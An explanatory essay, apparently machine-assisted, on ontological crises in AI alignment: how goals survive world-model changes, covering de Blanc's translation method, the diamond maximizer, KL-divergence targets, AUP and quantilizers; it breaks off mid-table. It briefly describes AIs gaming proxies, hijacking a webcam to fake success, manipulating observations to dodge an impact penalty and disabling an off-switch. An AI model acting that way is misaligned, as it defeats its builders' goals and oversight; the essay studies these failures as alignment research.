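# Goals an AI could keep when its world model changes: staying in distribution and optimising for the worst case

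## How a goal can lose its meaning when a world model changes

In AI alignment, an ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to things that its newest model of the world no longer contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the problem for agents that can upgrade or replace their own models. After such a change, the agent may no longer be able to tell which outcomes achieve its goal, and it cannot plan until it has a way to do so.

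Most work on the problem tries to translate the old goal into the terms of the new world model. Another approach is to give the agent a target that refers to nothing in the world, such as "stay within what is familiar" or "do as well as possible in the worst case". Whether such targets avoid the problem depends on what goes wrong with ordinary goals.

### Models, goals and proxies

An agent's *world model* is the internal description it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) writes it as a pair (p, T), where p relates states of the world to the observations they produce, and T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A world model can be wrong. For example, a pizza drone with a mislabelled map still has a world model, but it will fly to the wrong house.

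A world model's *ontology* is the set of things, states and relations it uses to describe the world. An *ontology shift* replaces one ontology with another, as happened when people stopped explaining fire and disease by spirits and curses and turned to phlogiston and miasmas, and again when they turned to oxidation and bacteria. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses this history in *Science-informed normativity* (2022).

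A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible course of events, higher for better. The drone's might assign 1 to every course of events in which the customer gets a hot pizza and 0 to all others. Builders can seldom measure what they want directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, such as the word "delivered" in the company's app. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a proxy stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. For example, a drone that maximises "delivered" records will drop pizzas in the hedge and record them as delivered. Two readings of one concept can diverge in the same way. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), two imaginary people look at the same data and each draws a line to define "happiness". One line puts Finland ahead of Costa Rica by 5 to 4, while the other puts Costa Rica ahead by 5 to 4.5.

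*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets later, as when a drone trained in summer flies into snow. This need not change the system's ontology, since the drone may treat snow as one more kind of weather. An agent's ontology can also shift while nothing around it changes, but the two kinds of shift are connected. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal world model. Such an agent therefore has a world model that it can revise.

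### An AI that makes diamonds

The standard example is an AI told to make as much diamond as possible, which comes from Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. The example is appealing because diamond seems easy to define. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the builders know about atoms and nothing deeper. In the version in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the AI's model represents each atom as a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function is a short program that counts the type-6 tokens whose lists hold exactly four other type-6 tokens. The AI then runs experiments and finds that a model based on quantum fields predicts the results far better than one based on atoms. The new model has no type-6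 tokens. If the program still runs, it returns zero for every plan, so a plan that fills a warehouse with diamonds scores the same as a plan that does nothing.

A chemist who learned that carbon atoms are atoms with six protons would count those, and would hardly notice the difficulty. Arbital calls this repair *utility rebinding* and treats finding a general rule for it as an open problem.

An agent without such a rule might do something stranger than stop. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable explanation of its inputs. If it were allowed only explanations made of classical atoms, it could not conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical. The simplest explanation left would be an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would therefore try to increase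 the amount of diamond in the universe containing that computer. According to Arbital, an agent that assigns the same utility to every universe without fundamental carbon would behave identically. Its choices would depend entirely on the small probability that atoms are fundamental after all.

The chemist's repair also doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. An AI that knows about neutrons can tell carbon-14 from ordinary carbon-12, which has two fewer neutrons and forms the same bonds, but the atomic utility function was defined in an ontology without that distinction. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, but it was written by people who already knew about neutrons. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, who have some but not all of the parts that make up a human mind. In an AXRP podcast interview (2022),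 Stuart Armstrong, who calls the break-up of old concepts "model splintering", said that a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it can be quite unclear how to extend a concept.

According to Arbital, a real system will probably run into this problem well before it discovers new physics, when it merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

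### Where the utility function attaches

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, has given a formal account of an ontology that locates the break. It starts from a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of observations. An ontology then consists of:

- a type of world state, that is, what a complete snapshot of the world contains;
- a probability distribution over the starting state;
- a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action;
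- an observation function, which gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe in each state.

Taylor's example is a robot vacuum cleaner on a row of ten squares. A snapshot records the robot's position and whether each square is clean, so there are 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 possible states. The robot starts on a random square, and each square is clean with probability one half. It can move left, move right, or suck, which cleans the square under it nine times out of ten. It observes only whether its own square is clean.

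The utility function takes a sequence of states, counts the clean squares in each, and adds up the counts, giving each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before. A three-step run with 5, 6 and 6 clean squares scores 5 + 0.99 × 6 + 0.9801 × 6, or about 16.82.

That sum doesn't include observations. If the robot learns that sucking works only half the time, its transition function and forecasts change, but the formula still applies. It also still applies if the robot gets a new starting distribution or a better sensor. The formula stops applying only when the type of world state changes, because the model no longer contains the states it was defined on. This happened to the diamond maker when its model changed from lists of bonded atoms to configurations of fields.

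### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc proposed using a map between the old and new models to transfer the utilities. The method covers models with finitely many hidden states. Each action x has a matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method relates the two models only through the actions and sensor readings they share.

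The map φ sends each *new* state to a probability distribution over *old* states. A new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. If a new state corresponds to "diamond" with probability 0.8 and to "graphite" with probability 0.2, and diamond is worth 1 and graphite 0, the new state is worth 0.8.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states play no role. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they nearly do, φ should nearly match them. To get this, de Blanc adds a return map ψ from old states to new ones and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The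 measure of closeness is KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are equal. The method picks the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and D adds up the divergences column by column. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which the text around it shows to be a slip.)

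De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A simple search program found several local optima. The best map from ten runs is shown below, along with two utility functions translated using it. The first, from de Blanc, is to stand at the right end. The second, added here as a harder test of the map, is to stand in the second cell from the left.

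| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, goal "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, goal "old cell 2" | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

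The goal of being at the right end carries over intact, as it should. Under the other goal, the new middle cell is worth about half as much as success, which is only a reasonable guess. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is fair for the old cells, each of which returns to itself at least 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle cell does so only 27.6 per cent of the time.

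Sometimes two maps between the old and new models tie for best. For example, a sealed box might have two settings. In the old model, the box holds a diamond, worth 1, in one setting and glass, worth 0, in the other. The AI can leave the setting alone or flip it, and its sensor reads "closed" either way. The new model has the same sensor reading and two states, p and q, which a flip exchanges. If p is matched with diamond and q with glass, each model simulates the other perfectly, so the total divergence is zero. The total is also zero if p is matched with glass and q with diamond. The AI should aim for p under the first map and q under the second.

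Mapping each state to a fifty-fifty mixture does not help. Every round trip between the models then ends in either state with equal probability, which adds a penalty of one bit for each combination of two states, two actions and two directions, or eight bits in all. The mixture also leaves the AI indifferent between diamond and glass. The AI might remember how it loaded the box, but de Blanc's criterion compares only transitions and sensor readings, so that memory would have to be added from outside the method. The corridor example avoids the tie because the agent can see which end it has reached.

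One critic of the method thought that φ should usually come from the evidence that prompted the change. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for converting old velocities into new ones. The critic's more serious complaint involved an agent that believes it lives on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to be as far along as possible. The agent then discovers that there are really a hundred positions. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, then positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, and the agent has no reason to go beyond 90. A smooth rule that values position x at x/10 seems closer to what anyone would have meant. A probabilistic map can soften the steps, but choosing the smooth rule over the stepped one still requires a preference about how to translate between the models, which neither model contains.

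De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it needed too much computation for large ontologies. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) takes the method's lesson to be that *small* changes of ontology should yield nearly equivalent utility functions, and the step from atoms to quantum fields is not small. Taylor raised a further worry about any such map, which is another case of Goodhart's law, with the translation as the proxy. A planning AI searches possible histories for the one with the highest translated score, so if the map sends even one terrible history to one that looks good, the search may find it.

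### The dispute over how much is at stake

A commenter on Arbital's article argued that the difficulty in the diamond example comes from how the example is set up, because nobody would build a serious system by writing "carbon" into a hand-made ontology. The system would instead learn what people mean from its perceptions, and the process that first taught it the concept could teach it again under the new physics. This is a good objection to hand-coding, but it moves the problem into the learning process. That process must extend the concept to cases that nobody has labelled, which raises the carbon-14 question again.

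Ngo worries about how many human values would fit a much more sophisticated ontology. One example is disapproval of betting. Every choice under uncertainty is a kind of bet, so someone with a good theory of uncertainty no longer sees betting as a distinct category and finds it hard to keep objecting to it. One reader disagreed, arguing that the category is fine because buying groceries is low-risk and placing a bet is not. Ngo suspects that happiness might also stop being a distinct concept given a complete understanding of minds. Ngo argues that human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which themselves evolved as proxies for genetic fitness. Rules of thumb tend to be messy, and messy concepts are hard to fit into a better ontology.

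Reasonable people may also disagree about how to translate a value into a new world model. *Science-informed normativity* describes two people who both refuse to coerce others and then come to see themselves as collections of competing subagents. One decides that bullying oneself through guilt is also coercion and gives it up. The other still cares only about coercing other people. They started from nearly the same value, and Ngo doesn't see a single reasonable answer to which of them translated it correctly.

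Thane Ruthenis replied that ontology shifts don't harm real values. For example, people still cared about each other after learning that everyone is made of atoms. On this account, either a threatened value has a concrete counterpart in the new world model, or the person really cared about something that accompanied it, or it was only ever a means to another end. Ruthenis suggested that surviving such shifts may be what makes something a value. Other readers raised the case of religious believers who think God is what makes other things good. For them, losing God is unlike a child's learning that there is no cake tonight. Another reader described a robot that values only pleasant experience and learns that its universe contains no experience. Ruthenis agreed that the universe is worthless to that robot.

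That answer is consistent, but much of its strength comes from defining an agent's real values as whatever survives the shift, which means no shift can damage them. Builders who asked for diamonds and got something else still have a problem, even if the AI never valued diamonds.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that an agent should rebind its values when its world model changes, but doesn't claim that this happens automatically. For example, someone who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should, by default, value that motion as they valued warmth, since that is what warmth turned out to be. The article acknowledges harder cases, such as a person who had always lumped the heat of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fireplace. It also says that an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent as one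 that rebound the value. So an AI could stop valuing diamonds without making a logical error, and builders who want it to rebind that value have to design it to do so.

In April 2026 the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argued that an AI devoted to paperclips would have to continually spend resources to keep the concept "paperclip" coherent through successive ontology shifts, and might lose out to rivals without that burden. In a forum exchange about the essay, one reader answered that people manage this easily, since physics undergraduates do not change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Another said that it depends on the shift, because losing faith in God can change a person's goals a great deal. A further comment described how radical quantum mechanics is, with its branching histories and probabilities that can cancel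 out, which makes the students' steadiness more striking. The essayist objected that a university course does not make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. The first reader replied that the change in goals would then come from the greater intelligence, not the ontology shift.

The reader's argument is logically stronger. But the students may be a poor guide to AI for another reason. They keep their everyday ontology alongside the quantum one and use the everyday one to choose their dinners. Arbital calls this a multi-level map, and its article reports that nobody had yet proposed a formal way to reason with one. An AI with such a map might keep a goal about diamonds as easily as the students keep their tastes. Their example would not help an AI that evaluates every plan in its most fundamental model.

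### Would any capable mind have the concept?

Translation is much easier if the new ontology already contains some form of the old concept. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that it usually will, because very different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the idea, considered both possibilities in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. If the hypothesis fails so badly that human concepts have no faithful translation into an advanced AI's ontology, the AI cannot hold human values or reliably follow instructions, since the words of an instruction have no exact meaning for it. Wentworth would then regard a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe as reasonable. If the hypothesis holds, most technical approaches to alignment might still work. He put the chance that the pessimists are basically right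 on this point at 10 to 20 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an AI's concepts may well match human ones where they serve only to predict nature, and he would not be surprised to find that an AI thinks about electrons. The mismatch should grow for concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand", since an AI may have nothing like human effort. Human values depend heavily on such concepts. If he is right, an AI is more likely to share our concept of diamond than our concept of kindness, so success in giving it a goal about diamonds would be little evidence that we could do the same with kindness.

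There is evidence that different learners form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already divided the world into categories much as adults do, and that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that, historically, concepts have repeatedly split, merged and changed their boundaries as explanations improved.

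Wentworth and Lorell also prove when a translation must exist. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent once either variable's value is known. The first agent can then be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses, exactly when X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine the first agent's variable. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium comes very close to meeting both conditions. You can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict the details of a distant one.

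De Blanc's first example of a goal in crisis was to keep a region of space at a certain temperature when the agent's physics changes from classical to quantum. The theorem suggests that temperature is about the safest thing such an agent could care about. But the theorem applies only if the old and new theories make the same predictions about the two parts, and for many pairs of things no variable of the required kind exists. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, and the agent still has to find it.

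### Goals about the agent's own inputs

An old way to avoid translating a goal is to define it over the agent's inputs. De Blanc notes that the set of possible input sequences stays the same when the rest of the agent's ontology changes. AIXI in its original form maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, and it can go on doing so however its model of atoms changes. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those. Arbital makes the same point with the example of an AI whose goal is for its webcam to show diamonds, which it can achieve by taking over the webcam and showing itself pictures.

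Such a goal keeps its meaning through every change of physics, but it isn't the goal the builders wanted. "Stay within what is familiar" and "do as well as possible in the worst case" look more promising, since neither mentions carbon or seems to be about a webcam. But an agent needs some description of the world to judge what is familiar or which case is worst, so it is unclear whether these goals avoid the need for translation when that description changes.

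## What it means for a target not to depend on the world model

The claim that a target does not depend on the world model can mean three things, and it is easy to prove one and then rely on another.

- *Statement independence*: you can write the target down without naming anything in the AI's world model. "Stay close to what is familiar" meets this test, and "make diamonds" does not.
- *Verdict invariance*: the target ranks the same plans in the same order after the AI redescribes the world.
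- *Persistence*: the AI goes on pursuing the target after it has learned more or changed itself.

None of these guarantees another. The instruction "turn to page 50" doesn't mention a particular book, but what you read there depends on the book in your hand. A goal about diamonds does mention carbon, yet if an AI merely started calling carbon "element 6" and updated its utility function to match, it would rank every plan as before. Persistence is a fact about the agent. An AI might follow "stay close to what is familiar" for a century while the plans it favours change completely, because its idea of what counts as close has changed. It might also drop a target whose rankings had never changed, for instance while rewriting its own code.

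### Four ways to redescribe the world

Suppose an AI controls a family's gas boiler. Its world model gives each plan *a* a probability distribution Pₐ over a set of states, which at first are just "cold" and "warm". Write P′ₐ for the distribution in the new model. The ontology can change in four basic ways:

- *Renaming* gives each state a new label. If "warm" becomes "state 7", then P′ₐ(state 7) = Pₐ(warm).
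- *Merging* treats several states as one. If the model used to distinguish "warm" from "hot" and now calls both "heated", then P′ₐ(heated) = Pₐ(warm) + Pₐ(hot).
- *Splitting* divides a state. When the AI learns about carbon monoxide, "warm" becomes "warm with clean air" and "warm with carbon monoxide". The two new probabilities must add up to Pₐ(warm), but the old model doesn't say how large each one is.
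- *New possibilities* are states that fall under no old state. If the old model had no place for a boiler explosion, the new one must take some probability away from "cold" and "warm" to make room for it.

Most real shifts split old categories and then merge the pieces differently. When doctors traced tuberculosis to a bacterium, they grouped most scrofula with consumption and separated both from other diseases with similar symptoms.

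De Blanc considered only utility functions on states, but a target can be any rule that scores plans. Suppose a target gives plan *a* the score V(a) under the old model and V′(a) under the new one. The target is verdict-invariant under a change if, for every pair of plans, V(a) ≥ V(b) exactly when V′(a) ≥ V′(b). If the change renames or merges states, the old probabilities determine the new ones, so there is only one case to check. If it splits states, the condition must hold however each plan divides the old probability among the new states. If it adds new possibilities, the condition must hold whatever probability each plan gives them.

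Sometimes a target should depend on the world model. A heating AI that learns about carbon monoxide, for example, should change its assessment of some plans. Builders would like a target that is sensitive to the distinctions that matter and no others. Which distinctions matter is a question about values, and it is not obvious how to answer it with a target that refers to nothing in the world.

### Staying close to a reference distribution

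KL divergence gives "stay within what is familiar" an exact form. If Q is the reference distribution and P is the distribution that a plan produces, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₛ P(s) ln(P(s) / Q(s)),

in units called nats. Suppose that Q describes how the house has been while people ran the boiler, and that the AI prefers plans with lower divergence. The formula mentions no boilers, so the target has statement independence.

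The divergence also stays the same under renaming, since the sum has the same terms under different labels. A bare threshold on probability density fails even this test, because stretching a scale changes densities. Merging states can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If the AI's ontology is so crude that it merges everything into a single state, every plan has a divergence of zero, so none counts as unfamiliar.

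Splitting has the opposite effect. Suppose the house has been warm half the time, and there was some carbon monoxide in the air for 2 per cent of that warm time. One plan keeps the house warm just as often but blocks the flue, so the air nearly always contains carbon monoxide when the house is warm. Another runs the boiler normally but for longer.

| | Cold | Warm, clean air | Warm, carbon monoxide | Divergence, two states | Divergence, three states |
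|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Blocked flue | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 1.87 |
| Longer heating | 0.4 | 0.588 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Before the AI knows about carbon monoxide, the blocked flue matches the reference exactly, since both are (0.5, 0.5), and it ranks above longer heating. Once the AI knows, the blocked flue's divergence is 0.01 ln(0.01/0.49) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.01) = 0.48 ln 49, or about 1.87 nats, and it ranks far below longer heating. So the target has statement independence but not verdict invariance.

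The chain rule explains the increase. The new divergence equals the old one plus a sum over the old states of the plan's probability of each state times the divergence within that state. For longer heating this sum is zero, because heating for longer leaves the share of bad air within "warm" at 2 per cent. A split therefore preserves the whole ranking if every plan divides each old state in the same proportions as the reference does.

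In this example the change of verdict is welcome. But suppose the new distinction were whether a curtain cord hangs to the left or the right, with the same numbers. The divergence would again be 1.87, and the AI would avoid moving the cord as strongly as it avoids filling the house with poison. Leaving one cord alone does no harm, but a finer ontology adds more trivial differences like this to the divergence, and they can outweigh the few that matter.

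New possibilities are worse, because the reference distribution Q doesn't cover them. If Q gives an explosion a probability of zero, any plan with the slightest chance of one has infinite divergence. If the AI instead sets aside a small probability ε for an explosion, which plan it prefers can depend on ε. In the model with only "cold", "warm" and "explosion", a plan that safely keeps the house warm 95 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.5 nats. Another plan has a 10 per cent chance of an explosion but otherwise matches the reference. With ε at one in a thousand, this explosive plan has a divergence of 0.37, so the AI prefers it. With ε at one in a billion, its divergence is 1.75, so the AI prefers the safe plan. No amount of old data about the house can determine ε if the old model had no way to record an explosion.

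### Expected utility

Expected utility, the standard example of a target that names things in the world, can do surprisingly well on the same test, depending on which theory of expected utility one uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts two. In Leonard Savage's theory, outcomes must specify everything relevant to their value. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too vague, and the agent must use "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" instead. On this theory, someone who misses a relevant detail has set up the problem wrongly.

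Richard Jeffrey's theory has no such requirement. It assigns a desirability to every proposition the agent considers possible, including propositions about its own acts. Divide a proposition p into any finite set of mutually exclusive ways it could be true, p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p).

The answer is the same whichever division the agent uses. For the boiler, let a cold house be worth 0, a warm one with clean air 10, and a warm one with carbon monoxide −90. Normal running is then worth 0.49 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 4. With only two states, the agent would calculate the value of warmth under normal running, 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, and halve it, which also gives 4. Warmth with a blocked flue is worth 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 90 = −88, so that plan is worth −44 with either division.

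Expected utility is therefore less sensitive to splitting and merging than KL divergence is, provided the AI carries its probabilities and utilities across. The result depends heavily on that condition. An AI that had never heard of carbon monoxide would have valued warmth at 8 under both plans and rated both at 4. Jeffrey's equation determines how the −90 should affect the AI's other judgements once it has that number, but doesn't supply the number.

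In 2020 the essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argued that Jeffrey's approach frees an agent from having to value complete physical descriptions of the universe. The agent can treat tables and chairs as no less basic than quarks, since it infers both from its senses. Ethan Bolker's theorem about Jeffrey's theory assumes that every proposition can be divided further, for example by how a coin would land, so there is no finest level of description to which values must be assigned. A reviewer of the essay agreed that the ontology problem is real but thought that this approach gives only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their desirability as it observes more. The reviewer preferred infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions but changes how agents take expectations,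 while admitting that it also has caveats.

### Targets about the agent's own observations, effort and actions

An agent could also try to *predict its own observations* as well as possible. It incurs a penalty of −ln p whenever it sees something it had given probability p, and it chooses plans with a low expected penalty. States don't appear in the penalty, so the agent can rename, merge or split them without changing how it evaluates any plan, as long as its forecasts stay the same.

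A new sensor, however, can change which option the agent prefers. Suppose the agent can watch either a lamp that is on nine-tenths of the time or a television showing static, and its camera records only "light" or "dark". The static always looks light, so its loss is zero, while the lamp's loss averages 0.33 nats per frame. With a camera that has ten black-or-white pixels, the loss for the static rises to ten times ln 2, or 6.9 nats per frame. The lamp's loss is still 0.33, so the agent now prefers the lamp. Even with the best possible camera, an agent with this target might just find a predictable place and stay there.

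*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) offers a more useful target built from observations. It aims to avoid de Blanc's translation problem by using reward functions that are "automatically defined in all ontologies". A state is defined by everything the agent would observe from there, under every way it might act, so two states are the same if no experiment could tell them apart. A reward function gives each state a value, and the value of a probabilistic mixture of states must be the average of their values.

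For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can see every ball's colour, but it can't work out the reward from colour until it has weighed some balls. The essay proves that every reward function of this kind (given a continuity condition) has an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. It also proves that every experiment that is certain to end defines such a reward function.

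This target assigns the same values in any two ontologies that make the same forecasts. It can also assign values to states that the builders never imagined, since a new state still produces observations. But it can't assign value to anything that makes no observable difference. In the sealed box example where de Blanc's method fails, the sensor always reads "closed", so this target would treat diamond and glass as a single state. A bodyguard robot that is destroyed saving someone has a similar difficulty, because every future after its destruction looks the same to it.

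The builders also have to supply a reward for every possible pattern of observations. If they start with a goal in one ontology, they must extend it to all the others, and according to the essay, the natural mathematical methods for doing this usually allow more than one extension. The essay suggests choosing the simplest one but does not settle the question.

*Limiting computation* can still make a target depend on the world model, although it looks like the safest way to avoid the world, since a target such as "Spend no more than a million steps choosing a plan" concerns only the agent's program. Merely renaming things can put the same plan within the limit or beyond it, because a calculation takes more work in some notations than in others, as when multiplying XLVII by XIX instead of 47 by 19. The limit also needs a boundary around the agent, which might otherwise hand the thinking to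 another machine, and that boundary belongs to a world model.

*Doing nothing* survives all four changes if the agent has a fixed list of actions and someone has marked one of them as "nothing". It is useless as a whole target, so designers use it as a benchmark and penalise an agent for departing from it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) distinguishes three such benchmarks. The first compares the world with its starting state, which penalises an agent even when the hands of a clock move. The second compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. Under this benchmark, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal has a reason to collect the reward and then throw the vase away. The third, which the paper adopts, compares acting with waiting afresh at each step. All three express the idea of doing nothing, but they can produce different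 penalties for the same behaviour. Someone must also decide which action counts as nothing, and a drone in the air would fall if that action were cutting its motors.

### Attainable utility preservation

The plainest statement that a target can be independent of the world model concerns *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a proposal by the AI researcher Alex Turner. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) lists properties that a measure of an AI's impact should have, including "The measure should be ontology-invariant", and uses a tick to show that AUP at least probably has this property. The essay also lists as a success that AUP does not require "any specific ontology". Not requiring a specific ontology is statement independence. If "ontology-invariant" means anything more, it means verdict invariance.

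AUP measures an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve *other* goals. Making one paperclip hardly affects what else the agent could do. Turning the planet into paperclips affects it enormously. In the version by Turner and colleagues, designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as it could, counting later rewards slightly less. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

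Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times the penalty divided by a scale, where λ sets how cautious the agent should be. One choice of scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose waiting would leave 10 units of one auxiliary reward within reach and 6 of another, and an action changes these to 8 and 7. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ at 0.67, a task reward of 1 falls to about 0.87.

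Turner and colleagues tried this in small grid worlds, where an agent was supposed to reach a goal without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of. Each auxiliary reward assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to each state, and as few as five of these rewards were enough to make an agent avoid side effects. The simplest version failed a test in which the agent could disable its off-switch, because it compared one step of action with one step of waiting and so missed the delayed effect. When λ was above 1, agents never ended an episode by reaching the goal, since ending it made all the auxiliary rewards unobtainable.

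That so few random functions were used, only five, suggests that the choice of auxiliary goals may not matter much, but random functions still have to be defined over a list of states. One critic considered a world model that comes to distinguish green vases from blue ones. Before the change, permanently repainting a vase leaves the agent in the same state and incurs no penalty. Afterwards, random rewards assign green and blue values that differ by a third on average, so repainting has an impact. The critic concluded that AUP is invariant only if one defines it over the coarsest description that still separates everything the true reward separates, and designers who don't know the true reward cannot be sure of finding that description.

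Turner replied that AUP was never meant to track such details. He argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so seizing power will count as a large change under almost any set of auxiliary goals. He defended the wider idea in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, written under the pen name TurnTrout (2019). His example is that even if you had no idea what anything is made of, a $20,000 bonus would feel as important as it does now. He concedes that the ontology can't be "ridiculous" and must let you represent what you care about.

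This is a good defence of AUP as a way to limit very large actions, but that last condition reintroduces values. Another critic imagined a robot that could kick a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters depends on whether the water was special to someone, and we can't learn that from any list of random goals.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* has a stronger answer to the repainted vase. Its auxiliary goals score sequences of actions and observations rather than states, so two ontologies that make the same forecasts yield the same penalties. But the agent can try to avoid the penalty by manipulating its observations. In the essay's example, the agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it inputs that make the other goals look as attainable as before. To prevent this, the essay proposes penalising actions that don't serve the agent's main goal.

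### What someone has to supply

Many targets pass some form of the invariance test, including ordinary goals whose utilities the AI has translated into its new world model. They differ more in what the builders or the AI must supply before they can be used to judge anything.

| Target | What someone must supply | Changes it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Low KL divergence over states | A reference distribution, restated in each new ontology | Renaming |
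| Expected utility, in Jeffrey's form | Probabilities and desirabilities | Renaming, merging and splitting, once both are carried across |
| Best worst case | A set of possible cases and a utility for each | Renaming and duplicating states, but not finding a worse case |
| Predicting observations | A fixed set of observations | Any that leave the forecasts alone |
| Reward for observable consequences | A value for every possible pattern of observations | Any that leave the forecasts alone |
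| Limited computation | A unit of effort and a boundary around the agent | None reliably |
| Doing nothing | An action that counts as nothing | All four, if the list of actions stays fixed |
| AUP, with random rewards for states | A list of states, auxiliary rewards, a "nothing" action, a scale and λ | Renaming |
| AUP, with goals about observations | Auxiliary goals, a "nothing" action, a scale and a penalty budget | Any that leave the forecasts alone |

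Most of the targets that do well in the last column are defined over actions or observations, which stay fixed when the states change. "Stay within what is familiar" can have the same advantage if its reference distribution covers actions, as it does for a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of such a distribution. At each decision, the AI then compares its own probabilities of turning the boiler up, down or off with those of the people who used to run it. The comparison needs no list of states, so learning about carbon monoxide doesn't change the result. But turning the boiler up is just as familiar an action when the flue is blocked.

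## Staying close to known behaviour

The best-known design that relies on a reference distribution over actions is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor presented in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was then a fellow, announced the work in *New paper* (2015), which describes a quantilizer as behaving like a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises expected utility.

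### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a reference distribution γ over actions, a utility function U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. For each decision, the quantilizer then does the following:

1. It estimates the expected utility of every action and ranks the actions from best to worst.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under γ, and stops when the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, it counts only the part that fits.
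3. It picks one of the actions it has counted, at random, in proportion to the probability it counted for each.

Suppose the AI that runs a family's boiler also controls the air vents. Its γ records what people have done on cold nights, its U is the predicted warmth of the house, and its world model doesn't include carbon monoxide.

| Action, from least to most warmth | Probability under γ | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
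|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heating alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn it up a little | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn it up full | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
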